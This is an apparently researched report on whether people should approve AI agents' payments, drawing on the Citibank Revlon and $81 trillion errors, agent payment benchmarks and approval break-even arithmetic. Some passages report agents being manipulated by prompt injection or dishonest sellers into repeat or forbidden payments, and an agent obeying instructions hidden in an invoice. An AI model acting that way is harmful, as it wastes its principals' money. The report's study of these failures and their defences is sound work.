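Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million, or 43% of the principal. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had an unusually strong reason to keep it, because their clients had lent the money and Revlon seemed unlikely to repay it, with the loan trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A timber supplier that is paid twice has no such claim to the second payment, so a company can reasonably hope to recover more than 43% from its regular suppliers.

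### The 2021 judgment and the 2022 reversal

Citibank began suing on 17 August, and the trial court promptly froze the disputed money. New York's restitution law normally lets even a careless payer recover a mistaken payment, but an exception called discharge for value can let a creditor keep the payment if it was owed the money. New York's highest court applied the exception in *Banque Worms* in 1991. A bank had sent nearly $2 million to its customer's lender after the customer had changed its instructions, and the lender kept the money.

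In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Revlon's lenders on the same basis. Revlon owed them exactly what they had received, they had not misled anyone, and in Furman's view they had no notice of the mistake. In May, he refused to freeze the money for the whole appeal but kept the existing freeze while Citibank asked the appeals court to do so, according to the docket in Justia's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

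The Second Circuit overturned the judgment in September 2022 for two reasons. It held that the lenders did have notice of the mistake, because the loan agreement required advance notice of any early repayment, they had received none, and the statements Citibank sent them that day mentioned only interest. It also held that the exception covers only debts that are already due, and this one was not due until 2023.

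The lenders objected that this would undermine the finality of wire transfers, because a creditor paid early could not be sure of keeping the money. The court replied that finality matters under New York law but does not outrank every other value. In December 2022, 28 months after the payment, the last of the ten managers agreed to return their share of the remaining $504 million, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*.

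A payment can therefore be final even though the payee has no right to keep the money. The court's reasoning may also help a company whose agent pays a genuine invoice a month early. The company could argue that the supplier was not yet entitled to the money, which is one of the grounds for cancellation under Article 4A. This argument is less certain because the company would have paid its own debt, whereas Citibank had paid Revlon's.

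Citibank also identified the recipients, sued them within days and had the money frozen, which a company that has paid a fraudster often cannot do in time.

### The $81 trillion credit

*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) traces the second error to four payments totaling $280. In mid-March 2024, a sanctions filter stopped the payments on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff quickly cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system. Citi's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete. A second employee assigned to check the entry missed them too, and the bank processed the credit at the start of the next business day.

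Ninety minutes after the credit was posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the credit several hours later. It did not need the consent of another bank or the customer, because the error had only moved money between two of Citi's own ledger accounts.

Citi said that its controls would also have stopped any money from leaving the bank. That is easy to believe for $81 trillion, which is more than any bank has and far above the $10 million limit on FedNow and RTP. Citi's statement would be less reassuring if the same error had turned $280 into $2.8 million, because an approver might not see that amount as obviously wrong and either network could have carried it.

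The error began when a safeguard raised a false alarm and diverted a harmless $280 payment from the normal process to an unfamiliar screen. A company that pauses its agent's payments for approval needs an equally safe way to release them, or the pauses may cause errors.

### Why one repair took hours and the other took years

| | Revlon payment | $81 trillion credit |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed the error beforehand | Three | Two |
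| How staff found it | Comparing the previous day's debits and credits | A problem with account balances |
| Time from payment to discovery | About 15 hours | 90 minutes |
| Where the money was | With 315 lenders | In Citi's own accounts |
| Whose consent Citi needed | Each lender's, or a court's order | Nobody else's |
| Time to repair | 28 months for the last $504 million | Several hours after discovery |

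Approval missed both errors, and later review found them. Finding the Revlon payment within 90 minutes would not have made it as easy to correct as the other error, because Citi would still have had to ask the lenders for the money. Citi recovered the money, but Gandel and Franklin write that the payment led to the removal of Citigroup's chief executive and to large fines.

A check before payment is more valuable when the payment can't be reversed, but it is no more accurate. If Citigroup had sent the Revlon money over an instant network, the senior manager would have read the same reassuring email and probably still approved the payment.

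Adding approvers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one error in a hundred. But if both wrongly believe that ticking one box is enough, the second reviewer adds no protection against that error.

It would be more useful to do some of the later review at the approval stage. Staff found both errors by looking at balances, and software can calculate a payment's effect on balances before releasing it. The furniture maker's approval screen could show the balance the payment would leave, along with any $18,400 payment the timber supplier had already received that month.

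### How many errors payment approvers catch

The two cases show that several people can miss the same enormous error, which is a good reason not to treat an approval as proof that a payment is right. They don't show how many wrong payments approvers stop, because rejecting a bad payment leads to no lawsuit and usually no news story. Experts also consider mistakes as large as the $81 trillion credit extremely rare, according to Fortune (2025).

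Gandel and Franklin saw an internal Citi report that counted 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023. A near miss here means that the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. The count leaves out errors that approvers stopped earlier, so the missing rate cannot be calculated from it. Former regulators and risk managers said near misses of this size were unusual at American banks, but banks do not have to report them, so there are no comprehensive public figures for comparison.

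Three months before the $81 trillion error, Kayhan (2024), a fraud risk executive at Citigroup, recommended dual approval to businesses because everyone makes mistakes and a second person can help spot them. The advice is sensible, but Kayhan does not estimate how many mistakes the second person catches.

The closest systematic data from finance concern trading. *Near misses in financial trading* (Leaver, Griffiths and Reader, 2018) analysed 1,000 near misses at one organisation. Slips and lapses contributed to 52% of them, and problems between people and software to 21%. Both Citi errors had causes like these. Teamwork helped prevent 65% of the errors, which is good evidence that colleagues catch mistakes. But we cannot tell from near misses how many errors nobody caught, and a manager approving an agent's payments alone has less help from colleagues than a trader on a busy floor.

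Experiments in other fields give some reason to doubt that checking by eye catches errors. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of entering data from 30 sheets. Students who checked their entries by eye did not do significantly better than those who entered the data once without checking. The students had no money at stake, so a finance manager might take more care, but the task resembles comparing an invoice with a payment screen.

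Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Second checks may still be useful, because most of the studies comparing the two did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently.

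Independence may be the most important condition. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, which are closer to confirming a colleague's answer. A record that two people checked something does not show which kind of check they did. The Revlon approvals were clearly primed, since each email told the next person what to expect.

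### Whether an agent would make the same errors

An AI agent may make different errors than a clerk. An agent could read the whole Flexcube manual before every transaction, and it would not overlook 15 zeros because it was tired or in a hurry. In response to the 2024 error, Citi stressed the need to eliminate manual processes and automate controls.

But both errors also arose from badly designed software, and an agent using the same screens might misread them too. It could repeat its mistake in hundreds of payments before anyone compared the balances the next morning. An agent may also make errors that a clerk rarely would, such as obeying instructions hidden in an invoice. The Citi cases don't show how often agents would make such errors.

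The Citigroup errors are more informative about the approver, who would still be a person. An agent can supply a fluent explanation with each proposed payment, which could prime a manager just as the emails about the wash account did. The furniture maker could reduce this risk by having the manager enter the amount and account number from the original invoice before seeing the agent's version. Software would then compare the two. This would take perhaps another minute per payment, and the manager would still need to verify the account number separately if the invoice might be forged.

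## When approval is worth its delay: experiments and a worked example

Human approval takes time, so a company has to weigh the errors it would prevent against the cost of waiting. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often AI agents make incorrect payments. The rest of the comparison is mostly arithmetic, although several of the figures are hard to find.

### An agent managing a bank's cash

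A bank that settles large payments one at a time has to balance its need for cash against the cost of delaying payments. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could do this without special training. They described a situation in a few sentences, asked the model to act as the cash manager, and repeated each prompt in ten separate sessions. They did not connect the model to a payment system, even a simulated one.

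| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 in cash, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent payment of $10 | Hold both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 in cash, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of an urgent payment of $10 | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| Choose how much cash to set aside for three periods, given the costs of cash, delay and borrowing | $5 | 8 of 10 |

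The model was fairly consistent, but some of its answers were questionable. Aldasoro and Desai did not consider its usual answer to the middle problem fully optimal, since it neither kept all the cash nor made full use of the money the bank expected to receive. In the simplest problem, the model held both small payments in all ten runs even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. This was not clearly wrong, because the prompt set no penalty for delay, but many treasurers would have released the payments.

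The model's explanation of the $5 answer contains a more worrying error. It calculates a 0.045% chance of having to borrow, based on two expected receipts both failing to arrive. But the bank would run short if either receipt failed, and the chance of that is about 1.8% on the figures in the prompt. The answer may still have been right, but a manager who relied on the explanation when approving it would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 40.

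Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode complete an online questionnaire. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for a person's help, but the questionnaire listed verifying or flagging the payment as possible answers. An agent at work would have to come up with those options itself.

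### Agents that pay twice

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested newer models with small amounts of real money. Twelve models each attempted 80 tasks that involved buying data to answer a financial question. They had to stay within a budget, $0.024 in one published example, and submit an expense report. The sellers were simulated, and some were dishonest.

Of the 960 attempts, 175 failed, and 119 of those included a payment or budget error. The trap most relevant to the furniture maker was a seller who asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought. Agents paid again in 52 of 108 such cases. Results varied widely between models, even those from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it faced, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

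The test rightly penalises paying twice, but its failure rate does not show how much money a client would lose. In one task, Sonnet failed because it paid a seller another $0.001 for a sheet of company figures. Opus refused, bought the sheet from a different seller for $0.010, and passed, although it had spent more.

Five of the twelve models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, made no payment or budget errors. This is a good result, but 80 tasks are too few to establish that an agent is safe. A model that made such an error in 3% of tasks would still have about a 9% chance of completing all 80 without one. A company paying 10,000 invoices a year would have about 300 errors at that rate, compared with 3 at a rate of 0.03%.

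Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway they used to run the models. They recommend checking receipts and listed prices before each payment. Software can do both, and repeat charges and excessive prices made up 112 of the 141 cases in which a trap succeeded.

### Attempts to manipulate agents

Between March and August 2026, a public contest offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could persuade an AI agent at a simulated bank to send money where it should not. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models. In tests that allowed payments only to certain recipients, the models on their own paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%. When software checked each order against the permitted recipients and limits before executing it, this happened in none of 69,297 runs.

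The software achieved this without blocking every payment, since 25,370 of those runs included a successful one. It worked because it looked only at the order and ignored the conversation. Many of the successful attacks made the agent believe that the recipient had already passed a check, but that belief did not affect the software.

Uchibeke's company develops the specification behind this check, so independent tests would be useful. Every run began with an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often the software would refuse legitimate payments. Like any mandate based on a list of recipients, the check would allow a second payment to the timber supplier unless a limit stopped it.

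Fraud by a genuine seller is harder to detect. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) generated artificial purchases from real purchase data, then added 20 kinds of fraud. Their software flagged 410 of 411 accidental double payments by agents. But it flagged only 3% of cases where a seller charged more than its quoted price, because legitimate prices also change. It did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds.

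A mandate's digital signature does not solve this problem either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested a shopping agent built on Google's AP2 standard, explains that an attacker can influence the agent before the user signs. The signature is then valid, but the purchase is not what the user wanted. A person who looks at the product might notice this, but software that checks signatures would not.

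### Why laboratory rates are not real error rates

Benchmarks include many traps because researchers would learn little from ordinary payments, which nearly always succeed. Researchers can use them to estimate how an agent responds to a trap, but not how often a particular company will encounter one. Suppose an agent pays half of all repeat charges, roughly the average that Chen and colleagues found. If one invoice in 1,000 is a repeat charge, the agent will wrongly pay 0.05% of its invoices for this reason. At a company whose suppliers never bill twice, the figure is zero.

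The number of runs can also make the results look more precise than they are. One contestant's session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments in Uchibeke's experiment, so a handful of ingenious contestants could have changed the result considerably. Real criminals may try harder for $10 million than contestants did for a few thousand dollars. But a deployed agent usually operates within payment limits and bank checks, and a newer model may resist attacks that worked on its predecessor.

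A company can better estimate an agent's error rate by having people approve all of its proposals for a few months and counting the errors they find. It should also plant errors in proposals that cannot be executed, to measure what share the approvers miss. If they catch 70% of the planted errors and find seven real ones in 10,000 payments, the agent probably made about ten, an error rate of 0.1%.

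### The same check before and after payment

Suppose a manager can check a payment either before the company sends it or after it settles, and the check is equally good both times. The comparison needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the payment is wrong
- A, its amount
- d, the share of errors that the check catches
- r, the share of the money that the company can recover after settlement
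- D, the cost of delaying the payment for the check

The company loses the whole amount when the manager misses an error, whichever order it chooses, so those losses cancel out. The manager catches an error in a fraction p × d of payments. Catching it beforehand saves all of A, while catching it afterwards saves only the recoverable part, r × A. Checking first is therefore better when

p × A × d × (1 − r) > D.

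The manager's wages do not appear because checking a transfer takes the same work before or after it is sent. Irrevocability affects the result only through r. If the company could always get all its money back, r would be 100% and the company would have no reason to delay transfers for approval.

Suppose p is 0.1%, d is 70% and D is $1. If the company can recover 10% of the money, checking first is better for payments above about $1,590, which is $1 divided by 0.001 × 0.7 × 0.9. If it can recover 90%, the break-even amount rises to about $14,290. The lower rate is close to what Brazilian banks recovered on disputed Pix payments in 2025, and the higher one might suit duplicate payments to regular suppliers. The $18,400 timber payment is above both break-even amounts, but checking it first saves an average of $11.59 at the lower recovery rate and only $1.29 at the higher one, against a delay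 cost of $1.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule, under which an AI agent should ask a person if its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. This is the same calculation for a perfect reviewer and payments that can't be recovered, except that it counts the reviewer's labour instead of the delay.

### Changing the error rate and the cost of delay

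The next table keeps d at 70% and r at 10%. With r at 90%, every amount would be nine times as large.

| Chance that a payment is wrong | Break-even if delay costs $0.10 | If it costs $1 | If it costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,590 | $15,870 | $158,730 |
| 0.1% | $160 | $1,590 | $15,870 |
| 1% | $16 | $160 | $1,590 |

A tenfold error in either quantity changes the threshold tenfold, so borrowing an error rate from a laboratory is dangerous. If the delay costs $1, the threshold would be $13 using the 12.4% of attempts that contained money errors in Chen and colleagues' tests, but $870 using the 0.18% from Uchibeke's experiment.

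If the timber invoice isn't due for two weeks, waiting a day costs nothing, and checking first is better for a payment of any size. But sometimes the cost of waiting rises with the amount, as with a discount for paying today. Dividing both sides of the formula by A shows that, with the same illustrative figures, waiting then makes sense only if it costs less than 0.063% of the payment. A 2% discount on the timber is worth $368, far more than the $11.59 that checking first would save on average. The IMF note's warning about liquidity is most serious for payments like this, because a larger payment does not make approval more worthwhile.

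Software can lower the break-even amount by choosing which payments need a person's approval. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong payments, the detection rate assumed in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food aid. Suppose it also flags 6.5% of correct ones, as Srivastava and Paul's software did. Among 100,000 payments with 100 errors, it would flag 80 of the errors and about 6,490 correct payments. A flagged payment would then have a 1.2% chance of being wrong, and the break-even amount would fall from $1,590 to about $130. The other 20 errors would go through without approval.

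For very small payments, the reviewer's wages matter more than delay, because a check may not be worth its cost even if it causes no delay. Srivastava and Paul found a median payment of $0.007 in their data and assumed that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. They put the break-even payment at about $0.05, where the checks and the losses they miss together cost no more than the total value of the payments. That is a lenient standard, because a company would normally want the checks to cost less than the losses they prevent.

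### How long a payment waits for an approver

An agent can propose payments at any hour, but human approvers are available only during working hours. Suppose they work from 8:00 to 18:00 every weekday, decide immediately when present, and receive proposals spread evenly over the 168 hours of the week.

A payment proposed during working hours does not wait. There are four 14-hour nights between working days, and a payment proposed during one of them waits seven hours on average. The weekend gap, from Friday at 18:00 to Monday at 8:00, lasts 62 hours, and a payment proposed during it waits 31 hours on average. Weighting each wait by its share of the week gives

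(56 ÷ 168) × 7 + (62 ÷ 168) × 31 = 2.3 + 11.4 = 13.8 hours, after rounding.

The weekend causes more than four-fifths of the waiting, which matters when a company decides where to add staff.

| Arrangement | Extra hours at work each week | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours each weekday | 0 | 13.8 hours | 62 hours |
| Add Monday to Thursday nights | 56 | 11.4 hours | 62 hours |
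| Add ten hours on Saturday and Sunday | 20 | 4.1 hours | 14 hours |
| Somebody always at work | 118 | None | None |
| On-call approver who answers in 30 minutes | 0, plus standby pay | 21 minutes | 30 minutes |

Even for an agent that works at night, adding two weekend shifts reduces the average wait far more than adding night staff, and takes about a third of the extra hours. If approvers earn $40 an hour and the agent proposes 200 payments a week, the weekend shifts cost $4 per payment. They remove about 70% of the waiting, so they pay for themselves only if the usual 13.8-hour wait costs more than about $5.70 per payment.

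An on-call approver is cheaper. Standby pay of $300 a week would come to $1.50 for each of the 200 payments, which is still more than the $1 cost of delay in the worked example. Somebody woken at 3:00 may also check payments less well. If they catch only half of the errors, the break-even amount rises from $1,590 to $2,220, even if the cost of delay stays the same. It seems sensible to call people only about payments that are both large and urgent.

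Many companies could avoid most of this expense by having the agent propose each payment at least three days before it is due. An approver would then see it in time, except around public holidays. Only emergencies and invoices that arrive late would need a decision at night.

A slower payment system, such as ACH, can also give a person time to intervene and may leave more ways to recover the money, but it delays correct payments too. If a manager is going to check the timber payment on Monday anyway, the company would do better to wait and then pay instantly. The supplier would probably receive the money at least as soon, and no wrong payment would be sent before the check. The slower system makes more sense for payments that nobody plans to approve individually, since a weekend review might still find an error before settlement.

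### Repeated errors, careless approval and wrongful refusals

The formula treats each payment separately, but an agent's errors often come in groups, as when Sonnet made duplicate payments at all nine opportunities. If a fault affects fifty payments of $400 over a weekend, the company could lose $20,000 even though each payment was far below the $1,590 threshold. The average loss may be no higher than with fifty unrelated errors, but a small company could find it much harder to survive losing the money all at once. A limit on total spending between reviews protects the company better than a threshold for single payments.

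Approval can also be worth more than the formula gives when errors repeat. A manager who catches one of the fifty will probably stop the agent and look for the rest, so the chance of catching each error is higher than 70%. The chance is lower than 70% if the manager shares the agent's misunderstanding, as the approvers at Citigroup shared each other's.

The share of errors that people catch may fall as they get used to the agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments became fewer and shorter. The agents may have improved, which would make more approvals reasonable, but Yu and colleagues think habit and growing workloads explain the pattern better. If the same effects halved the share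 of errors a payment approver catches, from 70% to 35%, the break-even amount would double to about $3,170.

The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited in longer queues rather than because reviewers spent longer reading it. The assumption that an approver decides at once is therefore optimistic.

People supervising agents also miss things from the beginning. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people worked with an agent that used a computer for them. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts at adding a pizza to a shopping cart and in ten of twelve at a harder task. Some participants had doubts about what the agent was doing but chose not to check.

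A more thorough check catches more errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checking drafts about companies' accounts caught 32% of the errors when they could look up one figure, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment counted each look-up as three minutes of work, so nine would take 27 minutes. Once a payment has waited all weekend, another half hour hardly matters to the supplier, so the manager might as well open the invoice. An AI reviewer could also do this kind of check at night, although it might make the same mistakes as the agent.

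The formula also leaves out correct payments that an approver refuses. If a manager refuses 1% of them and each refusal costs $50 in late fees and phone calls, this adds about $0.50 to the average cost of a payment. This raises the break-even amount from $1,590 to about $2,380. A mistaken review after settlement can also do harm, for instance if the reviewer accuses an honest supplier of keeping a duplicate payment, but the supplier has already been paid.

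### Compensation under the Agentic Risk Standard

Compensation can protect a payer even if nobody catches the error in time. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this called the Agentic Risk Standard. A third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. If the agent needs the user's money before anybody can judge the result, an underwriter can insure that money. The user pays a premium, and the agent's provider may have to post collateral, which it loses if the agent fails in a way the policy covers.

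In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The underwriter asks for a $0.20 premium and for the provider to post $1 in collateral. The $10 can be sent once both are in place. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the user claims the loss up to an agreed limit. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can cancel or sign a statement accepting the whole risk.

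When an assistant agent represents the user, the standard requires approval from the agent and from either the user or the underwriter. The underwriter can therefore take the place of the human approver. But the user still has to authorise the premium, so the furniture maker would need to agree on premiums in advance if it wanted the underwriter to approve transfers at two in the morning.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs. When the premium only matched the insurer's expected losses, users' average loss fell by 61%, but the insurer became insolvent. Adding 10% to the premium kept the insurer solvent. When they doubled the premium, users' losses fell by only 24%, because the share of insured jobs dropped from about 45% to 13%. They did not base the failure rates on real agents, and the average job had a 15% chance of failing, so these results are little help in estimating what insurance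 would cost a company whose agent is wrong once in 1,000 payments.

As a rough illustration using the worked example, suppose the insurer charges 30% more than the expected loss, and the company recovers 10% of the money when its own check finds an error after payment and nothing otherwise. Insuring the $18,400 timber payment without prior approval would cost about $22. With approval, the premium would be about $7 and the delay would cost $1. For a $1,000 payment, insurance alone would cost about $1.21, compared with $1.39 for approval and insurance together. Insurance could therefore plausibly replace approval for small payments, but for large ones it works better alongside approval.

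Insurance can weaken other safeguards, since a company that expects compensation has less reason to check its agent. To counter this, the insurer could require approval of large payments or make the company bear part of each loss. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) analyses a different problem, which arises when the insurer charges for each risky action. An operator might then save money by using an agent that often fails to act, unless the contract makes those failures at least as expensive.

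The parties must also agree in advance on what counts as a failure. An evaluator can easily tell whether an agent paid the same invoice twice, but an insurer would probably refuse to cover vague instructions, such as "buy good timber at a fair price", or charge heavily for them.
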